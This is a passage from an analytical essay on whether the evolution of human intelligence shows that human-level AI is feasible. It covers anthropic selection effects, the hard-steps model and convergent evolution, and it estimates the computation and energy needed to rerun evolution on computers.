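Culture is harder to simulate than a body. A simulated teacher who can do everything a human teacher does would already be a human-level AI, so engineers can't use one to build the first such AI. Chalmers's "other intelligent systems" have the same problem if they must start at human level. The systems could instead develop a culture together from nothing, as our ancestors did, but that might take a very long time. Using the culture people already have, through live teachers or records, would be much easier.

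Engineers may also need less of a body than Heylighen thought. Turing wrote in 1950 that legs and eyes needn't concern us too much, citing Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and became a successful author. Her case shows that a person can learn without sight or hearing if teacher and pupil can communicate in some other way. But she still had touch, a working body and a brain that evolution had adapted to both, so her case doesn't show that a mind could develop without any body.

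### The premise that survives

Premise 1 could be restated to allow for all this: *by mechanical means, evolution produced a genome which, in a living cell, builds an infant that can reach human-level intelligence through years of bodily experience among other people.* Little in this version is controversial apart from "mechanical". In it, evolution produces a learner and the beginnings of a culture, and upbringing supplies the rest of an adult's abilities. An engineer who wants to rely on this precedent therefore needs a design for the learner, as well as the experience and teaching or substitutes for them.

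## Whether evolution was merely lucky

Premise 2′ rests on an inference from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence to the claim that it can do so without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom explain that this inference is problematic because nobody could have watched evolution fail to produce observers. When a process succeeds the only time we watch it, we normally conclude that success wasn't wildly improbable, but in those cases we could also have seen it fail.

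"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" compares two scenarios. In the easy one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and human-level intelligence eventually evolves on most planets with life. In the hard one, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In both scenarios, everyone who asks how intelligence arose lives on a planet where it did. We should expect to observe our own existence either way, so it may not help us choose between them.

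This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers always find themselves in places that produced observers. Similarly, nearly all skydivers interviewed about whether their parachutes opened will say yes, however bad the parachutes are, because those whose parachutes failed rarely survive to be interviewed.

*What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman's slides for a talk, contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people could have evolved on a planet without it. If sonar were almost impossible to evolve, we would expect to live on such a planet. Its presence here is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because people couldn't have evolved on a planet without it.

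The problem also applies to everything our ancestors needed. The first living cell, the first complex cell, the first neuron and the layout of the Solar System may each have been a fluke. Every civilisation with a similar history would find all of them in its past, however unlikely they were.

The selection effect matters this much only if the universe is big enough. If the universe contained a trillion trillion living planets and each had a 1 in 10^1000 chance of evolving intelligent life, there would almost certainly be no observers anywhere, and our existence would count heavily against the hard scenario. But cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite, or finite but extremely large. In an infinite universe, intelligent life would almost certainly evolve somewhere even at those odds.

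### Ten rooms or a thousand

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a dispute about probability that philosophers haven't settled. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

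One answer uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of the set of actual observers of your kind. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because the coin is fair and you would exist in either case. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails. Finding that you are in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely under heads, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

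The other answer adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that, other things equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, leaving even odds.

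| | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the answer depends on whom you count as an observer of your kind, a group called the reference class. If you count only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the discovery gives you no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class. Under SIA the choice hardly matters, because widening the class adds observers, which raises a hypothesis's probability, but also makes you a smaller part of the class, which lowers it by exactly as much.

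Under SIA, oddly, you become almost certain of tails before you have looked at anything. Shulman's slides make this seem more natural by comparing it to a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. Under SIA, existing is evidence for tails, somewhat as receiving the call is. The comparison is imperfect because you were in the directory before the show began, and there was no similar list of possible people before anyone was created.

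### Applying the two assumptions to evolution

If you think the easy and hard scenarios are equally likely before considering selection effects, then under SSA, with evolved civilisations as the reference class, you should still think so afterwards. In both scenarios, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced it, so this finding isn't evidence for one scenario over the other. To judge which is more likely, you need facts that observers wouldn't be bound to find.

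Someone who accepts SIA should become almost certain of the easy scenario, because it leads to about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if biologists had evidence that made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, this person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

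Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which complicates the matter slightly. If it normally appeared much faster, there would be more civilisations in total but fewer that arrived as late as ours. SIA might therefore favour the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, usually taking several billion years and appearing on many but not all living planets.

We also see no sign of aliens. Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents life from commonly spreading through the galaxy. If the barrier comes before intelligence, intelligence is rare. If it comes afterwards, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or civilisations destroy themselves first, there can be many civilisations at our stage, which SIA makes more probable. Even someone who initially gave a late barrier a probability of only 0.1% would end up thinking it more likely than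 intelligence being extremely rare. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Katja Grace noticed that the lack of visible aliens, combined with SIA, should make us doubt that anyone can build very powerful AI, because such AI ought to be good at overcoming barriers to interstellar travel.

They think another consequence of SIA probably overrides this one. If conscious beings can exist inside computer simulations, simulated people who share our experiences could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Under SIA, even a small initial probability that we are simulated then becomes a near certainty. Similarly, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, after applying SIA, assign probability 1 to living in one.

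Many people consider this reason enough to reject SIA, because accepting it would mean settling one empirical question about biology and another about cosmology with almost no evidence from either field. Defenders can correctly reply that every theory in this area has strange consequences, and they can add that SIA's are acceptable. But it would be unwise to rest the evolutionary argument on SIA alone, since few people who doubt premise 2′ will be more confident of SIA than of their doubts.

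SIA matters even to someone who is unsure whether it is correct. Suppose someone gives SIA a 50% chance of being correct, considers premise 2′ almost certainly true if it is, and gives the premise a 40% chance if it isn't. Averaging the two cases gives the premise a probability of about 70%. We still need the biological record to arrive at the 40% estimate.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect only slightly weakens the evidence from convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages. Our ancestors had to develop memory, learning and tool use for us to be here, but octopuses developed them independently, and our existence didn't depend on that.

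Shulman and Bostrom write that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools.

Humans shared an ancestor with corvids, the family of crows and ravens, about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they deceive one another to protect hidden food. The common ancestor of humans and elephants lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its own reflection.

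Crows and octopuses make it less likely that the abilities they share with us were nearly impossible to evolve from a simple nervous system. But intelligence could be hard to evolve for other reasons. Suppose you start with a 10% chance that animal-level cognition is the obstacle, a 20% chance that the obstacle lies elsewhere, and a 70% chance that there isn't one. If crows and octopuses rule out the first possibility, the chance that intelligence is hard to evolve falls from 30% to 20/90, or about 22%, so most of the doubt remains.

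Our lineages may still share a very lucky inheritance. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. If so, their origin could have been arbitrarily improbable. Less visible inheritances may matter too. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, with very different anatomy, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which their wormlike common ancestor already had. Something equally obscure in that ancestor might have made large brains possible.

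The animals also share our planet's geology and history of disasters. Mammals and birds both prospered after an asteroid impact ended the age of the large dinosaurs. If that impact allowed clever animals to appear on land, then crows and elephants owe their abilities partly to the same accident as we do. Octopuses are better evidence because life in the sea had a different history, although the impact affected the sea as well.

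Another worry is that octopus or crow brains might work on principles that stop well short of human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards a program that does everything people do. The ease of evolving such brains would then be weak evidence about how easily human-level intelligence could evolve or be built.

Recent work on birds bears on both worries. In February 2025, *Science* published several comparisons of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025), compared its development in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have circuits that process sensory information in much the same way, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain.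 This suggests that the two groups evolved the circuits separately rather than inheriting them complete from an ancestor that lived 300 million years ago.

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) compared individual cells and found that chickens share most of their types of inhibitory neurons with mammals and reptiles. These neurons dampen the activity of other neurons. But chickens' excitatory neurons have diverged outside the hippocampal region.

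Evolution seems to have built similar circuits twice from partly shared parts. This makes it less likely that the common ancestor already had the hard part of the wiring, and it is some evidence that crow brains aren't wholly unlike ours. It doesn't show that the parts were easy to evolve, since birds and mammals both inherited many of them. The circuits are also sensory, and having them isn't the same as being able to reason.

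The largest gap in the evidence is that only the human line has reached human-level intelligence. If the last stretch were easy, we might expect it to have happened more than once. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that humans differ from other animals as much as they seem to. They cite a comparison of species that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks some precursor in other animals. Other animals also use tools, learn socially and communicate, so humans may differ in how far they have developed each ability and in having all of them together.

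The first species to evolve human-level intelligence may also prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Biologists still debate whether our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If newly intelligent species usually block others in this way, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily. This removes an objection to premise 2′ but provides no evidence for it, because we would also be alone if intelligence were hard to evolve.

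In his slides, Shulman listed three interpretations that remain open. Human-level intelligence may follow fairly easily from a simple nervous system. There may be a hard step between crows or apes and humans. Or the brain of the wormlike ancestor may have been unusually easy to extend, and we find ourselves descended from it because intelligent observers don't evolve on planets without such a brain. We can't tell which is right from the animal evidence alone.

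### Locks and a deadline

When we appeared is also a clue to how lucky evolution was. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so we appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late appearance in Earth's habitable period suggests that intelligence is rare. Nobody knew how long evolution typically takes to produce a scientific civilisation, and Carter saw no reason why it should be close to the time that a star keeps a planet habitable. The typical time is therefore probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early. Since we didn't, he concluded that it is probably much longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. Observers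 exist only on the exceptions, where it evolved in time.

Carter supposed that the delay was due to a few hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. He first proposed one or two, assuming that Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. Later estimates cut the remaining habitable time to around 1 billion years, which allows for more hard steps, and Carter updated his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

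*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) illustrates the link between the time left over and the number of steps with an example about locks. Someone has to open five combination locks in sequence by trial and error. The locks take, on average, 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours to open. Many people try, each has only one hour, and we hear only from those who open all five.

The successful people's average times on the two easiest locks are close to normal. But they spend about 12 minutes on the third lock and about 14 minutes on each of the last two, with another 14 minutes to spare at the end. To succeed, they have to be lucky enough to open every hard lock within the hour, so they spend similar times on the hard locks however difficult each one is. A lock that normally took a million years would take them about the same time as the other hard locks. Similarly, we can't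 tell how hard an evolutionary step was from how long it took on Earth.

We can still learn something about how many hard steps there were. Suppose each step has a small, constant chance of happening per unit of time. The chance that a step happens within a time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*, and the chance that *n* such steps happen in sequence is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. The difficulties of the individual steps cancel out when we consider only planets that complete all *n* steps within a habitable period *T*, so the share of these planets that have done so by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*.

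With 4.5 billion years gone and 1.1 billion left, *t*/*T* is 4.5/5.6. For one hard step, about 80% of successful planets succeed as early as Earth did. The share falls to about 22% for seven steps, 1.3% for twenty, and 3 in 10 billion for a hundred. Hanson's calculation for seven steps, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, gave 21%. If the model is right, Earth's timing would be unremarkable with seven hard steps, surprising with twenty, and close to impossible with a hundred.

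The timing evidence rules out one scenario that would worry an AI researcher, in which the human brain depended on hundreds of separate, extremely improbable steps. It doesn't rule out the 1 in 10^1000 scenario, because a single step could be that improbable and the formula would give the same 80%.

The model can also be used to estimate roughly when the hard steps happened. In its simplest version, if human intelligence completed the last hard step, each earlier one is equally likely to have happened at any point in Earth's previous history. If there were seven in total, the chance that any of the other six happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that this period contains at most one hard step. But the chance that at least one of the other six happened in the 560 million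 years since our common ancestor with octopuses is about 55%, so for that longer period we have to rely more on evidence from animals.

It matters where in evolutionary history a hard step occurred, because engineers don't have to repeat every step. If the lucky step was the origin of life or of multicellular bodies, engineers who already have computers can ignore it. A lucky step in the design of brains would be a much bigger obstacle. Premise 2′ as written requires the entire history to have been non-hard, but the weaker claim that intelligence was non-hard once nervous systems existed would be enough, provided that a program can replace whatever was special about neurons. Shulman and Bostrom note that models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well, but may still leave out something subtle that matters.

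The model assumes that life keeps each step once it has taken it, but an asteroid could wipe out every organism that carries an important innovation. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended Carter's model to include disasters that undo a transition. Where disasters are frequent, a planet that takes a long time between steps will probably lose the earlier ones, so the planets that complete them all tend to be the ones that did so quickly. This selection effect is the acceleration in the title, and it would make Carter's formula underestimate the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom accept this, but they think that at plausible rates of disaster, the greater number of opportunities in a long period largely offsets this effect.

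Evolutionary dead ends are another problem for the timing evidence. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare kind can develop into a human-level brain, and whichever kind appears first takes over. Intelligence would then be rare, but the planets that had it would show no sign of delay, so the timing of evolution on Earth could not reveal this kind of luck.

### Waiting for oxygen

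In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examined five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. People consider these steps improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once.

Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that a step may have happened several times, but all but one of the resulting lineages died out and left no recognisable trace. Plants and most algae, for example, can photosynthesise because one of their ancestors absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium in much the same way, only about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic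 species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about the second event.

Alternatively, the first lineage to take an evolutionary step may prevent others from taking it, as humans may have done to rival tool-users. Early photosynthetic bacteria could have occupied the best habitats before any competitor had perfected photosynthesis. Their descendants also filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

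This leaves Carter's question of why we arrived so late. Mills and colleagues answer that Earth was not habitable for humans until late in its history. The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need oxygen at 53–59% of today's level, and Earth's atmosphere seems to have reached that reliably only about 400 million years ago. People therefore could not have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history, however easily they might have evolved. After that, we appeared fairly quickly. Complex cells and animals also could not appear until oxygen rose, although they needed far less of it.

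If this is right, Carter was wrong to dismiss the possibility that intelligence evolves easily but something delayed it. The main argument that our late arrival shows intelligence to be rare would then no longer count against premise 2′. The paper does not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and most of its explanations are possibilities without direct evidence. Evolution could also have been lucky in Earth's geology. If planets rarely accumulate enough oxygen, intelligence would be rare for a reason that has nothing to do with how hard brains are to design. That would make premise 2′ false, but it shouldn't make human-level AI harder to build, because machines don't need oxygen.

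Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each transition might well have waited for the right environment, but that the overall pattern still needs explaining. The great transitions are spaced fairly evenly, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, which he thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He also asks why the universe looks empty if intelligence evolves easily.

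The spacing of the five candidate steps is weaker support than it seems. Mills and colleagues report that the longest gap between them is only two to three times the shortest. In the simplest hard-steps model the gaps are random, and four random gaps would be that similar at most one time in ten, so the record is, if anything, too regular for the model. People also assembled the record partly by looking for widely separated events. Hanson's question of why we see no alien civilisations is harder to dismiss, though the answer might be something that happens to civilisations after they appear.

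Outside scientists have not reached a consensus. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025) quotes the astrobiologist Michael Wong, who thought the case was no "slam-dunk" but probably the best anyone can make at present. Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist, agreed that Carter's basic model neglects environmental delays, but he has added them in a forthcoming paper and thinks that hard steps remain. The physicist Paul Davies considered the origin of life the biggest unknown, because we don't understand the process and so can't estimate its odds.

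Telescopes may eventually provide evidence about how easily the early steps of evolution happen. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolves easily and oxygen then accumulates, astronomers should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets. Watson expects them to find signs of only the most primitive kinds of life, and thinks we should know who is right sometime this century. But even finding many such atmospheres wouldn't show how likely the later steps are, which matter more to AI researchers.

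### Two verdicts

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. Under SIA, premise 2′ has strong support. Under SSA, they found "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support", mainly because convergence and timing are both evidence against intelligence being extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems had appeared. They accepted that, without SIA, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

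That reading seems fair, and later doubts about the hard-steps model have changed it less than one might expect. If Mills and colleagues are right, we lose some of the evidence that there were few hard steps, but also the main reason for thinking there were any. The evidence from octopuses and crows doesn't depend on the model. We still have no independent evidence about the transition from clever animals to people, except that it was short.

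Chalmers replied to them in 2012. He was fairly sympathetic to SIA, and he agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is evidence that selection effects don't undercut. He also considered an objection from the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who had suggested that evolution might depend on more complexity than we could reproduce in the time available. Chalmers granted that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. But he answered that engineers need only a process similar enough to produce an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route, and that artificial evolution already had some strong results after a few decades. He admitted that this argument was not conclusive.

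He still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but the two worries together led him to say it was probably best to give it "a secondary role" and make the emulation argument the primary one. He pointed out that one sound argument is enough to establish that human-level AI is coming.

This retreat was sensible for his purposes, because the emulation argument doesn't depend on how brains arose. It is less helpful to people trying to build AI without copying a brain.

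## What it would cost to rerun evolution on computers

Instead of copying a brain, engineers could try copying evolution. Premise 3″ is the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to do this on a human timescale. The usual estimates assume premise 2′, so they cover the computation needed to simulate one planet on which evolution needed no special luck.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom, like Legg, began their estimate with the first nervous systems. They thought the earlier molecular evolution, which a programmer can skip, might have accounted for a large part of all the selection that ever took place. They then counted the neurons that a computer would have to simulate.

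About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has almost a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and everything else, which gives 10^25. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million humans, who had under 10^18 neurons in all, less than one ten-millionth of the total.

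The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000. A model that represents whole groups of neurons could take 100 to 1,000 times less computation per neuron than the very simple one.

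With the very simple model, 10^25 neurons take 10^28 FLOP/s. At that rate the simulation runs at nature's own speed, so the rerun takes a billion years. Finishing it in one year takes a computer a billion times faster, at 10^37 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole run comes to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. The same arithmetic for the other models gives:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year rerun | Total FLOP |
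|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range agrees with their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a thousand times too low. Their coarsest model uses 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they subtracted the same three orders of magnitude twice.

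The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would not close the gap. At the pace they assumed, a century of progress from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s would reach about 10^31, which is the bottom of the published range but a thousand times short of the corrected figure of 10^34.

A one-year rerun also has a problem that extra hardware can't fix. Each simulated second would have to pass in a nanosecond, and in that time light travels 30 centimetres and a typical processor completes a handful of clock cycles. The generations can't be simulated in parallel, because each is born from the one before it. If a programmer gave the animals shorter lives, the rerun would no longer be faithful. Letting the program run for much longer than a year could soon exceed the human timescale in premise 3″.

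### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, which she defined as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates of the computation required on several biological quantities. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. She used it because she thought our methods ought to be about as efficient as natural selection.

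Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes Cotra's derivation, which multiplies the time since nervous systems appeared by a rate of computation. The time is about 600 million years, or very roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra based the rate on nematodes, which are tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she assumed that each one's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Taking 10^21 as the number of worms gives 10^25 FLOP/s.

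Today's seven billion people, at an assumed 10^15 FLOP/s each, come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the 10^25 FLOP/s in Cotra's estimate. But there were far fewer people for almost all of history, so Cotra treated the average animal as a nematode. Multiplying that 10^25 FLOP/s by 10^16 seconds of evolution gives 10^41 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate is 10^34, but this is a rate. Converted to a total, it is 3 × 10^41, three times Cotra's total of 10^41. Comparing the rate directly with her total would make the estimates appear to differ by a factor of ten million. The factor of three arises because Shulman and Bostrom used a billion years of evolution, while Cotra used 600 million and rounded down.

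The two estimates agree partly by coincidence. A well-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in all, some 33 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's animals. But she allowed about 33 FLOP/s for each neuron, while their coarsest model allows 1, so the two differences cancel. If a rerun needed the very simple neuron model instead, the total would be 3,000 times Cotra's, and with the most detailed model it would be about 40 billion times hers. Nobody knows how much detail a simulated animal needs to evolve as a real one would.

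### What the neuron count leaves out

Both estimates cover only nervous systems. Sempere objects that a neuron's behaviour depends on what the animal senses, so a computer would have to simulate the animal's surroundings too. He compares this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its developers had to simulate the board as well as the player. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computing power, but simulating an ocean full of competing animals might take a great deal.

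As reference points, he offered the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a detailed simulation of the whole planet, which might be too much for present supercomputers. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that over a billion years, one copy of Minecraft would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere on a purpose-built machine would add about 4 × 10^29. Even the atmospheric simulation would increase Cotra's total by only a few trillionths.

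One copy of Minecraft could not serve as the environment for 10^21 worms. Suppose we allow as much computation for the environment as for the brains, which doubles the anchor. That would be enough to run one computer able to run Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. This might be plenty for a few large animals, but about 50 million worms would share each computer, leaving 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings. If every worm needed its own computer of that size, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The environment could therefore take a negligible share of the computation or nearly all of it, depending on how much detail small animals need.

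Cotra had considered the problem in her report, and thought that running the environment would probably take no more computation than running the AI, since video games take roughly as much computation as the programs that learn to play them. For an AI trained on text or images, the environment takes almost none. Her reply is reasonable for the way companies train AI now, but weaker for a rerun of evolution, where the other animals make up much of the environment and keep changing.

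Shulman and Bostrom expected that a good environment for evolving intelligence would be quite unlike nature. It could consist of abstract problems that reward reasoning but not fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Such tests might take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life. They also considered letting simulated brains control robots in the real world, but thought it might take millions of years to repeat the important developments in real time.

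The abstract environment may well work, but it weakens the link with evolution, because we know that intelligence evolved on Earth and nobody has evolved it in a world of puzzles. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could plausibly evolve, and gave up. They realised that a smaller world with fewer animals would be based on somebody's guess about what might be enough rather than on what evolution needed.

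Neuron counts also leave out the range of designs that evolution could try. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin raised this in a review of Cotra's report. A brain's wiring is much more complicated than that of the artificial networks of 2020, and it can change during an animal's life. If a program can only vary the settings of one fixed kind of network, it could use all 10^41 FLOP without trying anything like a brain. Lin thought researchers didn't yet know how to specify the range of designs evolution had explored, so she couldn't estimate how much computation it would take to search it.

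The amount of computation also depends on when the simulation starts. Hannun notes that starting earlier means building in fewer assumptions about what matters, but takes more computation. He favours starting with something like the first large multicellular organisms, about a billion years ago, because they were still fairly simple and most of evolution's time had already passed. That agrees well with the two estimates, although he based his curve of biological complexity on his own judgement. Shulman and Bostrom cite a contrary argument by Eric Baum, that the genome's organisation already contained something valuable to AI before there were any neurons. If he is right, the simulation should start earlier, when nearly all living things were microbes. There are more than 10^30 microbes today, compared with 10^19 insects.

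### Atoms and sunlight

The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* rejects neurons as the unit for this estimate. Counting neural activity makes sense for a child's learning, because that activity improves the child's brain. But evolution changes a species' DNA, and an animal's brain affects that only by helping the animal survive and breed, as its heart and stomach also do. The post therefore proposes simulating whole organisms and their surroundings down to the molecules.

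The estimate assumes one operation per second for each atom, with 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a further factor of a million for other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is a typo. One operation per second for each atom is also much too low. Simulations of molecules typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so each simulated second takes about 10^15 steps, and a realistic total would be at least 10^75 FLOP.

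The post is right that evolution gives brains no special status. But a programmer only has to simulate whatever makes an animal succeed or fail, and it is hard to believe that this includes every atom in its liver. Even the post says there is little reason to think anyone will run into this limit.

We can check the totals against the energy available to evolution, without deciding which parts of nature matter. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, which rises with temperature. Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, used this limit to estimate the most computation that evolution could have done. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, which would be enough to erase about 10^47 bits at 3 degrees above absolute zero.

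He then reduced this in several steps, which Ahuja and Schmidt set out. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than that. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy, and evolution used perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth of the sunlight. This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The temperature correction follows from physics, but the others are guesses. Without the guesses, the limit is about 10^54 bit erasures, which is too high to be very useful.

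Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Cotra's estimate by assuming that all sunlight was converted into computation as efficiently as in a human brain or body. They reported upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's total. These figures seem to cover a single year. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so one year of sunlight comes to 2 × 10^38 FLOP and a billion years to 2 × 10^47. That is about a million times Cotra's total, so the method doesn't tighten her estimate. Applying Erdil's discount for unused sunlight lowers the result to between 10^44 and 10^45 FLOP, which fits his estimate.

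A better starting point is the energy that living things captured. Winfield estimated this from photosynthesis in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. Plants and algae now capture about 3,000 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), nearly six times what people used in 2010. He assumed half as much a year for the roughly three billion years before plants covered the land. The total is 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules, which was all the energy available to life that depended on photosynthesis. A computer as efficient as a brain could perform about 3 × 10^44 FLOP with that energy.

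Cotra's figure looks plausible next to this. At the same efficiency, 10^25 FLOP/s takes about 6 exajoules a year, or 0.2% of the energy that photosynthesis captures. Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed simulation would take more than 10,000 times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would use far more operations than the neurons themselves can usefully perform. Simulating something can take much more energy than the thing itself uses, so an energy limit on evolution's own computation doesn't limit how much computation a rerun would need. All these conversions depend on the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey by Joe Carlsmith in which the estimates run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

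Winfield also estimated a lower bound by counting only our ancestors, from single cells to hominids. For each of seven stages, he guessed a population size and multiplied it by the number of generations and the energy each individual used before reproducing. He reported about 8,000 exajoules, but the numbers in his table multiply to about 800, or roughly a year and a half of human energy use at the 2010 rate. The upper bound is about seven billion times larger because it includes the energy used by organisms that weren't our ancestors, such as the insects that dominate the neuron counts. Our ancestors ate some of those species, fled from others and competed with many more. Winfield doubts that anyone can ever work out how many of these species were necessary for our evolution.

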